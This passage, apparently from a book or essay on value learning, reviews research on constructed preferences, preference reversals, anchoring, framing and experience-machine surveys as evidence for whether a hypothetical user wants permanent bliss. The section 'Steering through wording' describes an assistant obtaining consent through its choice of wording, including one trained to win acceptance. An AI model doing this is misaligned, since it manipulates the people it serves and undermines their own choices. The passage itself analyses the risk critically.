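If only pleasure counts, as one hypothesis holds, nobody acting for Alex's good should secretly pay for the real notes. If he never learns which notes he has, the real ones give him no more pleasure than the fakes, and the bonus he loses might have given him some. Most participants apparently thought otherwise, and they chose with money at stake, which no survey about bliss has asked anyone to do.

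However, the money was Alex's, so Arrieta and Bolte have to assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) tested that assumption for choices about risk and delay, in an experiment where choosing for someone else cost the chooser something. Most commonly, people were more cautious and less patient when choosing for another person. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't refute it, because the choice between the books is of a different kind. A participant might also have paid for the real notes because giving a stranger a forgery felt dishonest, regardless of how it affected his welfare.

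The results also don't show how much people would give up. In the earlier example, bliss with no engagement beats Ruth's present life if pleasure has more than 60 per cent of the weight. Someone who put 80 per cent on pleasure and 20 per cent on everything else would care about more than feelings, but would still be better off accepting bliss. Participants in the experiment weighed the authenticity of two handwritten notes against a bonus of at most $50. Measuring how people weigh the rest of their lives against intense pleasure would require stakes that no ethics board would approve.

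Arrieta and Bolte also asked their participants, without payment, whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine, and planned to compare the answers with the choices about the books. A strong correlation would show that people who say they value reality also tend to pay for it, at least with a stranger's money, and this would give some support to the many survey answers about the machine.

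## Preferences formed while answering the question

Comparing what people say with what they do assumes that they have a preference that their words might misreport. But Ruth may have no preference about permanent bliss until someone asks her. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while choosing or answering, instead of retrieving it from memory. If Ruth's preference about bliss is constructed, careful questioning can't uncover what she already wants, because being asked helps form her preference.

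Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* illustrates three views of preference with a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, a preference is like a body temperature, which people can misread. On the second, it is like the multiplication table, which people know. On the third, people form the preference when they are asked about it. Slovic favours the third view for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, homes and surgery, and permanent bliss is less familiar than any of these.

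### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between the bets in several pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If they were consulting a stored value, they should also have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern called preference reversal.

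Random mistakes can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing, and it did not fit. In about 42 per cent of all responses, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, while in only 3 per cent they chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher. The researchers think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then reducing it too little to allow for the chance of losing. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the probabilities influence them more. On average, the students priced the long shots at $3.56 more than they were worth and the safe bets at 7 cents less.

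The students in that experiment were only imagining the bets. In another, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six always made the reversal when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of them out of it. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning how they could become a "money pump". Suppose a student prices the long shot at 700 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 700, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for 400. The student again owns neither bet, but has lost 300 points. The last two students understood this and still refused to change anything, saying their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

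Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets that Slovic describes, the first bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and a chip was worth 25 cents. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the safer first bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the second.

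The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings with experiments designed to address 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. They also occur without risk. In a later study that Slovic describes, 74 per cent of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75 per cent put a higher immediate cash value on the $2,500.

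Another experiment comes closer to Ruth's situation. Irwin and others asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 per cent did both. The researchers had predicted this, because people look for reasons when they choose, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air.

Something similar could happen with bliss, though nobody has tested it. If the assistant asks Ruth to choose between bliss and her present life, she will probably look for a reason she could defend to her sister, and her mother's Sundays are easier to defend than her own enjoyment. If it asks how many years of her present life she would exchange for one year of bliss, she has to compare amounts, and the intensity of the pleasure may matter more. She could refuse bliss when asked the first question and rate it well above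 her present life when asked the second. A value learner that fits one reward function to both answers would treat the conflict as carelessness, although she may have answered both questions with care.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The opposite case is harder for a value learner to detect, because the answers all agree. In one experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 132 people listen to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. They asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure.

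Everyone then went through nine rounds, naming the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. In each round, a computer drew a price at random. If it was higher than the price they had named, they heard the sound and received the computer's price. Otherwise there was no sound and no payment. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much could lose them a payment they would have accepted, and asking for too little could mean enduring the sound for less than they thought it was worth.

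People who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They had all heard the sound, so they didn't need the figure to judge it. Nine rounds of experience did not noticeably narrow the gap. Yet their answers were very orderly. Across all groups, the average price was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were much the same whichever figure people had considered first.

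In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, 90 students made the starting figure from the first three digits of their social security number, so 678 became $6.78. Those with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, while those above it asked for $5.76. People have no fixed price for the sound at first, so an irrelevant number can influence their first answer. They then remember that answer and try to be consistent with it, and they know they should be paid more for a longer unpleasant sound. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary first answers and consistent later ones "coherent arbitrariness".

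One of these students would give a value learner sensible answers, always wanting more money for more noise. The learner could fit a reward function to her answers and predict her next price well. But her answers wouldn't show that a different social security number would have led to a different reward function, and asking her more questions would make the learner more confident in the one it had.

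The same thing could happen in a long conversation about bliss. Suppose each of Ruth's answers has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the assistant starts with even odds on whether she wants the procedure. She then says yes to ten differently worded questions. If her answers are independent, the odds that she wants it rise to about 4,800 to 1. If she repeats her first answer nine times just to stay consistent, the odds are only 7 to 3, even though the transcript is the same.

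Some of people's attitudes seem firmer than the prices they state. The students with the social security numbers also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and their starting figure had no detectable effect on the ranking. So Ruth may be quite sure that she would prefer bliss with her friends to bliss without them, even if she has no settled view on whether to accept either. But in another experiment, Ariely and colleagues found that arbitrary figures could also influence how people traded one unpleasant experience for another, so taking money out of the question doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

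### How well the number effect has held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for those who had considered 10. The difference was 29 per cent, against 50 per cent in the original, and was not statistically significant. These averages were calculated after capping very high answers, as the original researchers had done, and were almost identical without the cap.

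Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that these results were consistent with the original ones and were not a failed replication. Maniadis and colleagues acknowledge that the plausible ranges of the two studies overlap, and that one small experiment can't settle the matter. The original data for that experiment are lost, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

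Larger reviews suggest that the effect exists but varies widely. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on how considering a number affects people's subsequent judgements of all kinds. It reports a large effect overall, even after a correction for unpublished studies, but a smaller one or none when the number is random or when people have a financial incentive. Maniadis took part in a review of 53 studies about prices, which found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported, and no clear influence of incentives. The social security number therefore probably has less influence than the original experiments implied. The evidence for preference reversals is stronger, since sceptical economists repeatedly tried to eliminate them and failed.

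### Preferences that people discover with practice

Plott, who had failed to make the reversals go away, later defended a different view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive and inconsistent, but later choices get closer to what suits them.

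Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. But people who lose money every time they contradict themselves will learn to stop, and this doesn't show that they had their final ranking from the start.

Ariely and colleagues' market for an unpleasant sound gives a reason for doubt. The researchers first asked everyone in a group of six to eight students about the same figure, either 10 cents or $1. The students then wrote down the payment they wanted, and the three who asked for least heard the sound and received the amount that the fourth-lowest had asked for. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the low and high groups did not converge. The average payment was 8 cents in the groups asked about 10 cents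 and 59 cents in those asked about $1. Someone watching only one group could easily have thought that its members had discovered what the sound was worth to them. Still, the experiment took about 25 minutes, and Plott could reasonably reply that people need longer.

Participants in the experiment with fictitious goods could discover each good's value because the researchers had assigned one. It is unclear whether Ruth has anything comparable to discover about bliss. If she does, Plott's conditions give a reason to distrust her first answer, since she would give it before any practice or feedback. She can make the choice only once, and any feedback comes too late to change it.

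### One poetry reading with two descriptions

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same option because it is presented differently. For example, in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) told 146 Berkeley students that their professor would read Walt Whitman's poetry aloud for 15 minutes the following week. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. They then told everyone that the reading was free. Of the students first asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to know the time and place, compared with 8 per cent of those first asked about being paid.

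Perhaps the students had taken the first question as a hint about how good the reading would be. In a further experiment with 81 MIT students, the professor therefore read for a minute first, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which question they answered. Both questions appeared on the same page, so the students could see that the assignment was arbitrary. The gap was no smaller than before, with 49 per cent willing to attend for free after the question about paying, compared with 9 per cent after the question about being paid.

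These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people had a view of their own. If the question about paying made some people keener and put no one off, about 9 per cent would have attended after either question, 51 per cent would have stayed away after either, and the remaining 40 per cent would have attended only after the question about paying. Fewer than one in five of those who said yes after that question would also have said yes after the other.

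The three experiments all came from the same team and used the same professor's poetry readings, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Ariely and colleagues also chose an experience that people could see as either a treat or a chore, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or clearly bad. A whole life of intense pleasure does not sound clearly good to everyone, even though intense pleasure itself does. Ariely and colleagues suspect that decisions about marriage, jobs and emigration are even easier to influence than decisions about a poetry reading, because they involve so many different experiences. But Ruth would presumably think much harder about a permanent procedure than students do about 15 minutes of poetry.

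### What an assistant could do with unstable answers

The assistant could put the question to Ruth in many ways and average her answers. This reduces the influence of any one wording, but the result depends on which wordings are included. At MIT, average attendance across the two questions was 29 per cent. Adding two more questions about paying that had the same effect as the original one would have raised the average to 39 per cent. A designer would have to choose which descriptions of bliss to include and how much weight to give each, and there is no obvious way to do this without already having a view about bliss.

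A stricter rule would accept only answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. If Ruth still says yes when the assistant describes bliss as unappealingly as possible, her yes is much better evidence of a preference than one obtained with a flattering description. Likewise, a no counts as a preference only if she still says no after hearing the flattering description. The 40 per cent in the middle have expressed neither preference, but a system that books the procedure only after a firm yes will treat them as though they had refused.

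Such a test is also hard to run on one person, because she remembers what she said before. In one of the sound experiments, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a different figure before pricing each one. For some, the figures were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the others the order was reversed. For the third sound, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents after considering 90, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63 after considering 10. The first figure still had more influence than the latest. If the assistant starts with a cheerful description and then tries a grim one, Ruth's second answer may mostly reflect the first description. Leaving several months between the questions would probably help. The assistant could also try out its wordings on other people, giving each person only one, to find out how much such answers tend to depend on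 the wording.

Another approach is to accept that the question creates the preference and try to create it well. Slovic describes proposing, with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein, that designers of environmental surveys work like architects, who help people build a value they can defend, instead of like archaeologists digging for one that is already there. The designers would break a decision into parts, ask people about each, and combine the answers openly. The assistant could ask Ruth separately about pleasure, her mother, her friends and her control over her own life, then show her what her weights imply and let her revise them.

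This would expose some confusions, but people's answers would still depend on how they were asked. In one study of road safety, people compared a programme that saved more lives with one that cost less for each life saved. When asked to choose between them, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Ruth's weights for her mother and for pleasure could depend just as heavily on how she supplies them.

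The assistant could also conclude that there is no answer yet. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people's preferences may rank only some pairs of options, because their goals are too different to measure on one scale. Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. If Ruth were indifferent between bliss and her present life, a small improvement to either, such as a free holiday before the procedure, should make her prefer it. If she still couldn't say, her preferences probably don't rank the two, and the assistant shouldn't record this as a tie or a probability of 50 per cent.

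Leaving the question open is worse for Owen than for Ruth. But he can have a very firm view about his pain even if he has none about permanent bliss, and the assistant can act on that view in the meantime.

### Steering through wording

Any assistant that has to raise the subject must choose how to word it. The poetry reading suggests that an assistant seeking agreement could use that choice to get it without saying anything false. Ruth might consent if the assistant opened by asking what she would pay for the procedure, and might not if it asked how much someone would have to pay her to undergo it.

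This can happen without the assistant intending it. If its designers train it on past conversations and reward it when people accept its proposals, it will tend to adopt phrasing that gets them accepted. The number effect could also increase acceptance. The review of 53 studies found stronger effects for numbers that were not random, and a remark such as "most people your age would pay $50,000" is not random and sounds like useful information.

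Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean found a similar difficulty in medicine. Doctors who leave decisions to their patients mean to respect the patients' own preferences. But if patients form those preferences while their doctors explain the options, the doctors are helping to shape them. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. He gives no simple rules for doing so, but argues that it takes a more involved conversation than usual.

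Being open about how a question's wording was chosen may not stop it from influencing people's answers. The MIT students could see both questions and knew that a digit had determined which one they would answer, but the question still made a large difference. Ruth's assistant could honestly tell her that it picked its opening at random and show her the alternatives, and her answer might still depend on the opening. Her consent would be safer if people with no stake in her answer fixed the wording in advance and tested it on others to see which way it pushes them.

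## What people say when offered an experience machine or a bliss pill

Since about 2010, philosophers have asked students and members of the public whether they would give up ordinary life for a more pleasant one supplied by a machine or a pill. Most of these philosophers wanted to settle an argument about hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Their surveys come closer to the permanent bliss offer than any others, and the answers vary greatly across the many wordings used.

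### Nozick's machine

The scenario behind nearly all of these studies comes from "The Experience Machine", a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). The machine's user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain and believes that the experiences she has chosen are real. She enters for life, but every two years she comes out for "ten minutes or ten hours" to choose her next experiences. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. In a second version, from 1989, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and there are no breaks. Nozick stresses there that the question is whether to plug in for the rest of one's life, not whether to try the machine.

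Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that we want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He didn't survey anyone. Many philosophers agreed with him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of twenty-eight who wrote that the scenario refutes hedonism or similar theories.

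Nozick also said he wasn't asking whether the machine would be better than a life of torture. His question is therefore about lives like Ruth's, and we can learn little about Owen from a refusal by someone with a good life.

### Most students refuse

In August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. The survey used seven scenarios, including Nozick's 1974 version, and each student read one. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

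Nozick correctly predicted that most people would refuse, but many of the students gave reasons that had little to do with valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused had rejected some term of the scenario, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. Typical examples are worrying that the machine will break down or won't deliver the bliss, although the scenario rules out both. Another 10 per cent showed what Weijers called overactive imagination, such as finding the machine scary or unnatural. According to the encyclopedia, however, finding the machine unnatural isn't clearly a mistake, because Nozick himself gave its artificiality as a reason to refuse.

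These misunderstandings alone can't explain the majority. If we exclude both groups, and assume that nobody who accepted the machine made a similar mistake, about 37 of the remaining 50 students (74 per cent) still prefer reality.

In 2018 Guido Löhr used several versions of the scenario to test whether philosophers follow the instructions better than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others showed imaginative failures of one kind or the other. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. One of them said they could not ignore "my husband and son", and another said a girlfriend would be sad.

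Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on what the survey is for. A philosopher testing hedonism wants to know whether the machine would be good for the person inside it, so the husband and son are irrelevant. Ruth's assistant has to work out whether she would choose the procedure, and her mother is a good reason not to. Removing every answer that broke the rules before the assistant learned from these surveys would deprive it of some of its most useful evidence. Worries about a breakdown, however, would be mistakes in Ruth's case too.

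### Turning the offer round

People may also refuse the machine because they don't want to exchange the life they already have for any other. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies of this status quo bias. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. If the students had cared only about which they liked better, about half should have swapped, but only about 10 per cent did. In the other, two groups of electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

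Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. The test presents the same choice with the other option as the current state. If people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, a preference between reality and pleasure can't by itself explain their choices.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tried such a reversal on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In the scenario, as described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger arrives on a Saturday morning, tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all your life because of a mistake, and asks whether you would like to leave. There were three groups of 24 students. De Brigard told the first group nothing about their real lives, the second that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were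 really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could return to reality. Of those told nothing about their life outside, 54 per cent wanted to return. Only 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners did, and those told they were really artists in Monaco split evenly. De Brigard took this as evidence against the assumption that people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality. He thought they valued the life they already had, whether or not it was virtual. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence.

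The encyclopedia article gives only the 13 per cent, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. People who would rather stay in a pleasant machine than go to prison may be choosing to avoid prison. The group given no information is a fairer comparison, and a slight majority of that group chose reality even though it meant leaving the only life they knew.

Comparing that group with the students in Wellington gives a rough estimate of how many people would stay in whichever life they already had. If the bias only ever keeps people in their present state, about 54 per cent would choose reality from either starting point, 16 per cent would choose the machine from either, and the remaining 30 per cent would stay where they were. This estimate is very imprecise because it relies on a group of only 24 students. The true share who would leave the machine could easily be anywhere from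 35 to 72 per cent, so the share who would stay where they were could be anywhere from 12 to 49 per cent. The two studies also took place in different countries and used different scenarios, and De Brigard never gave his own students Nozick's version.

Basil Smith raised another problem in 2011. In Nozick's scenario, other people can plug in too, and the machine supplies the experience of friends. A person who leaves De Brigard's machine has to start again in a world where she knows nobody. She may want to stay for the sake of the people she loves, even if they are simulated, and this isn't the same as irrationally preferring things as they are. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life the students had known, 59 per cent chose to stay. Smith used a similar scenario that put more emphasis on starting afresh, and 71 per cent of his more varied sample, drawn from two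 countries, chose to stay.

Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made the status quo bias look considerably larger than it was, but thinks a substantial part would remain after allowing for this. In his own reversed scenario, a philosopher at a conference learns that she lives in an experience machine and visits reality, which is slightly duller and contains almost none of her friends and family. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this version, but he bases this on his experience of presenting it to people, and the missing friends could explain the difference here too.

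### Choosing for Boris

Reversing the scenario makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias then favours the machine. Weijers therefore designed a scenario with no single status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked respondents what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", leaving aside the effects on his family and anyone else.

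This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. One of Weijers's own notes gives a sample of 77, while a later article by another philosopher gives 82. The smaller number is probably right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5 per cent and no whole number out of 82 comes to that. The survey shows that many more such students favour the machine in this version than in Nozick's, where 16 per cent did. It doesn't show that a majority do, because with 77 respondents the true figure could lie anywhere between about 43 and 65 per cent.

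In the workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks the difference into steps. Tidying up Nozick's scenario while keeping the choice about oneself accounts for about 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger adds about 12 more, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality adds another 12.

The second step is awkward for a value learner. Weijers uses a stranger because people may judge more rationally when they are less involved, but they may also overlook what a stranger would lose. The story doesn't mention, for example, a mother whom Boris visits on Sundays. If Ruth would recommend the machine to Boris but refuse it for herself, her assistant has no obvious reason to treat her advice to Boris as the better guide to her own wishes.

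An earlier run of the survey suggests that small details also matter. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60 per cent) chose it for Boris. In the later version, it only felt to people in the machine as though they made such decisions, and 54.5 per cent chose it. The difference could easily be chance, but the two versions described rather different lives.

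### When family and friends have gone in

Weijers returned to the question of relationships in the 2018 workshop slides. He recruited Americans with at least a high-school education through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and checked that they were paying attention. He asked them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. In the scenario, they had already tried one and found the experiences far more enjoyable and varied than ordinary life. The machine would also remove any experience of illness or disability. Everyone else in it would be simulated, including improved versions of their favourite people.

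Of 140 respondents, 42 per cent said they should accept. Weijers calls the scenario basically a clean version of Nozick's, but the share is more than twice what he found in Wellington. This survey was done six years later with different people, and its scenario left out the tank and the electrodes and added freedom from illness. Any of these changes could have contributed to the higher share.

Another 101 people read the same scenario, except that all their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places in machines of their own, so respondents would have no contact with the real people whatever they decided. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept. The 26-point difference between the groups is much too large to be chance, although both were told to ignore how their decision would affect their families.

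The share of people who stayed out fell from 58 to 32 per cent, but this doesn't support the slides' conclusion that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The percentages measure how many people stayed out, not how much they valued reality. If most people were close to indifferent, a small loss of value could change many minds.

The shift also needn't mean that people were inconsistent. Suppose the machine scores the same as bliss in the earlier example. Someone with an ordinary life, scored (6, 6), should then accept if pleasure has more than 60 per cent of the weight. If losing everyone she knows reduces her life to (4, 3), she should accept if pleasure has more than a third of the weight. With these invented scores, both results follow from the same fixed preferences if 42 per cent of people put more than 60 per cent of the weight on pleasure and another 26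 per cent put between a third and 60 per cent on it.

For the same reason, Ruth's answer may soon change. She might refuse bliss this year because of her Sundays, and accept it in the year after her mother dies. An assistant should therefore store her refusal as a comparison between bliss and the life she had when it asked, rather than as a fact about bliss.

Weijers also found that, in the first group of participants, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. One step up the depression scale would lower someone's chance of refusing from 58 per cent to about 44 per cent. We would expect this if people compare the machine with the lives they have, and it suggests that Owen would be more willing than Ruth. But Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, which he himself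 called "fishing". Depression also didn't predict the answers in the second group, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Two equally happy lives

The surveys on Boris and on people already in a machine encouraged hedonists, because a majority no longer seemed to favour reality once researchers had reduced the biases. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people who recommend the machine to Boris may still think reality is good for him in itself. His life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, and they may think that so much extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more people said they would leave the machine for a mansion in Monaco than for a prison cell.

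Cosker-Rowland tested whether reality matters at all by describing a man, Boris, who would be equally happy in the machine or in reality from then on. Half of his best experiences had come from the machine and half from reality. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

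The questionnaire had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland anticipated the objection and pointed to the written explanations, in which only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference and most said reality mattered in itself. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. So the missing box probably didn't create the majority, though it may have discouraged some people from thinking of that answer.

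Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, raise a more serious difficulty for comparisons of this kind, known as the freebie problem. If people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, it makes sense to choose it as long as there is any chance that it matters. Even someone who was 99 per cent sure that only pleasure counts would choose the real life. So the 90 per cent majority rules out a population of completely convinced hedonists, but the people who chose reality might still give it up for slightly more pleasure.

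Like the experiment with the handwritten notes, this leaves open how much else people would give up for more pleasure. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) argues that respondents were already answering a question of this sort. On this view, their answers are estimates of gains and losses, not direct judgements about what is valuable, which helps explain why they vary with the scenario. An assistant can learn something from such estimates if it knows what each respondent thought she was gaining and losing, but the surveys recorded this only in a line or two of explanation.

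### Pills that change how life feels

Some people may dislike the machine because it is a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested this in 2018 with a short version of Nozick's scenario and an alternative in which a pill supplies the pleasant experiences. The share who accepted rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. They also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which 89 per cent were willing to take.

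The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the experience pill isn't comparable with the machine, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still sees the real world and loses only the feelings that suit the situation. This is a flaw for a philosopher interested in the value of reality, but an advantage for Ruth's assistant, because permanent bliss wouldn't require false beliefs either. If Ruth took such a pill, she would still know that her mother no longer recognised her, and would feel wonderful about it or in spite of it.

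Nozick objected to something like this in 1989. He wrote that people want their emotions to be fitting, and that it isn't clear they want to be happy constantly. He thought we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". About half of the people Hindriks and Douven asked seem not to have found this objection decisive. But a pill may also sound like something one can stop taking, whereas the bliss procedure is permanent.

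The difference between 53 and 89 per cent suggests that people are more willing to improve what they can do than how they feel. The comparison is imperfect because better functioning also brings pleasure and requires giving up very little. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) had earlier found that healthy young people were much more reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were than traits such as memory. An advertisement that presented a drug as enabling the person's self rather than enhancing it removed this reluctance. Many people would probably count their emotional life as fundamental, so an assistant that described bliss as "letting the real you be happy" might get a different answer from one that described it as a change of mood.

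### Pure pleasure for everyone

Kelly Inglis's 2021 study came closest to asking about bliss without a simulated life. According to the encyclopedia, it was the first study of its kind at a Chinese university. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. She asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent of participants said yes.

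This is the lowest acceptance in any of these surveys, but Inglis asked about the future of the whole world, so it may not be the best estimate of how many people would accept permanent bliss for themselves. Ruth could be horrified by a world in which nobody writes, builds or looks after anyone, and still want the procedure for herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that including everyone may encourage people to make a moral judgement instead of thinking about what is good for each person. It also suggests that respondents may have imagined the pleasure as boring, which contradicts the scenario, or reacted with disgust to the comparison with heroin.

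Nozick's machine deceives people, which may put them off, but it also offers them the experience of novels, friendships and adventures. Someone who would love those experiences might find pleasure with no particular content much less attractive. Surveys about the machine could therefore understate or overstate how much people would want such pleasure.

### What the answers are good for

A value learner could combine all these surveys and look for an average. The shares who choose the machine, the pill or the pure pleasure are spread very widely:

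| What respondents considered | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Pure pleasure for every sentient being | 5% |
| A machine for a stranger, with no gain in happiness | 10% |
| Nozick's machine | 16% |
| A machine in 2062, with family and friends outside | 42% |
| Staying in a machine, with nothing known about life outside | 46% |
| An experience pill | 53% |
| A happier life in a machine for a stranger who has lived half his life in one | 55% |
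| A machine in 2062, with family and friends in their own | 68% |
| Staying in a machine, with a prison cell outside | 88% |

The average would depend on which versions researchers happened to include, as with Ruth's answers to different wordings. To get a starting probability for Ruth, the assistant would have to decide which row resembled her case, and it could justify almost any number by choosing a different row.

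It would also go wrong if it treated each share as a measure of how strongly people feel. If it applied the usual choice formula, with β at 1, to the 42 per cent who accepted the machine in 2062, it would conclude that accepting is worth only about 0.3 points less than refusing, for everybody. Ruth prefers a window seat by 2 points on the same scale, so people would seem to care far less about how they spend the rest of their lives than she does about where she sits on a plane. But the 42 per cent who accepted and the 58 per cent who refused may all feel strongly about their choice. One answer from each person can't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. As Stevenson notes, the main surveys didn't let people say that they didn't know, or how hard they had found the choice.

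Comparing answers across versions of the scenario is more useful than looking at the share of people who accept in any one version. People are more willing to accept the machine when the alternative is worse, or when they would lose their families either way. They choose reality when they lose nothing by it, but many will give it up for enough extra pleasure. This is reasonable evidence that most people care about both pleasure and other things, which counts against both extreme hypotheses about Ruth. It doesn't show whether the weight she puts on pleasure is above or below 60 per cent.

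The comparisons also show what Ruth needs to be clear about before she answers. Her assistant should find out whether she expects to go on seeing the people she loves, what she thinks will happen to them if she refuses, and whether she believes the pleasure would last. It should also ask whether she would return to her present life if she had been in bliss for ten years and, contrary to the terms, had one chance to leave. If she would neither enter bliss nor leave it, her refusal may reflect a preference for whatever life she already has more than an objection to bliss. She might reply that she is attached to her life and sees nothing irrational in that, and survey results alone would not justify the assistant in telling her she was wrong.

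## How people respond to intense pleasure that is real

People who answered the surveys about machines and pills had to imagine the pleasure. A few people have felt something like it through an electrode, a seizure, a mood disorder or years of meditation, and researchers have recorded how some of them responded. These records are the closest we can get to revealed preferences about bliss.

### Levers and buttons

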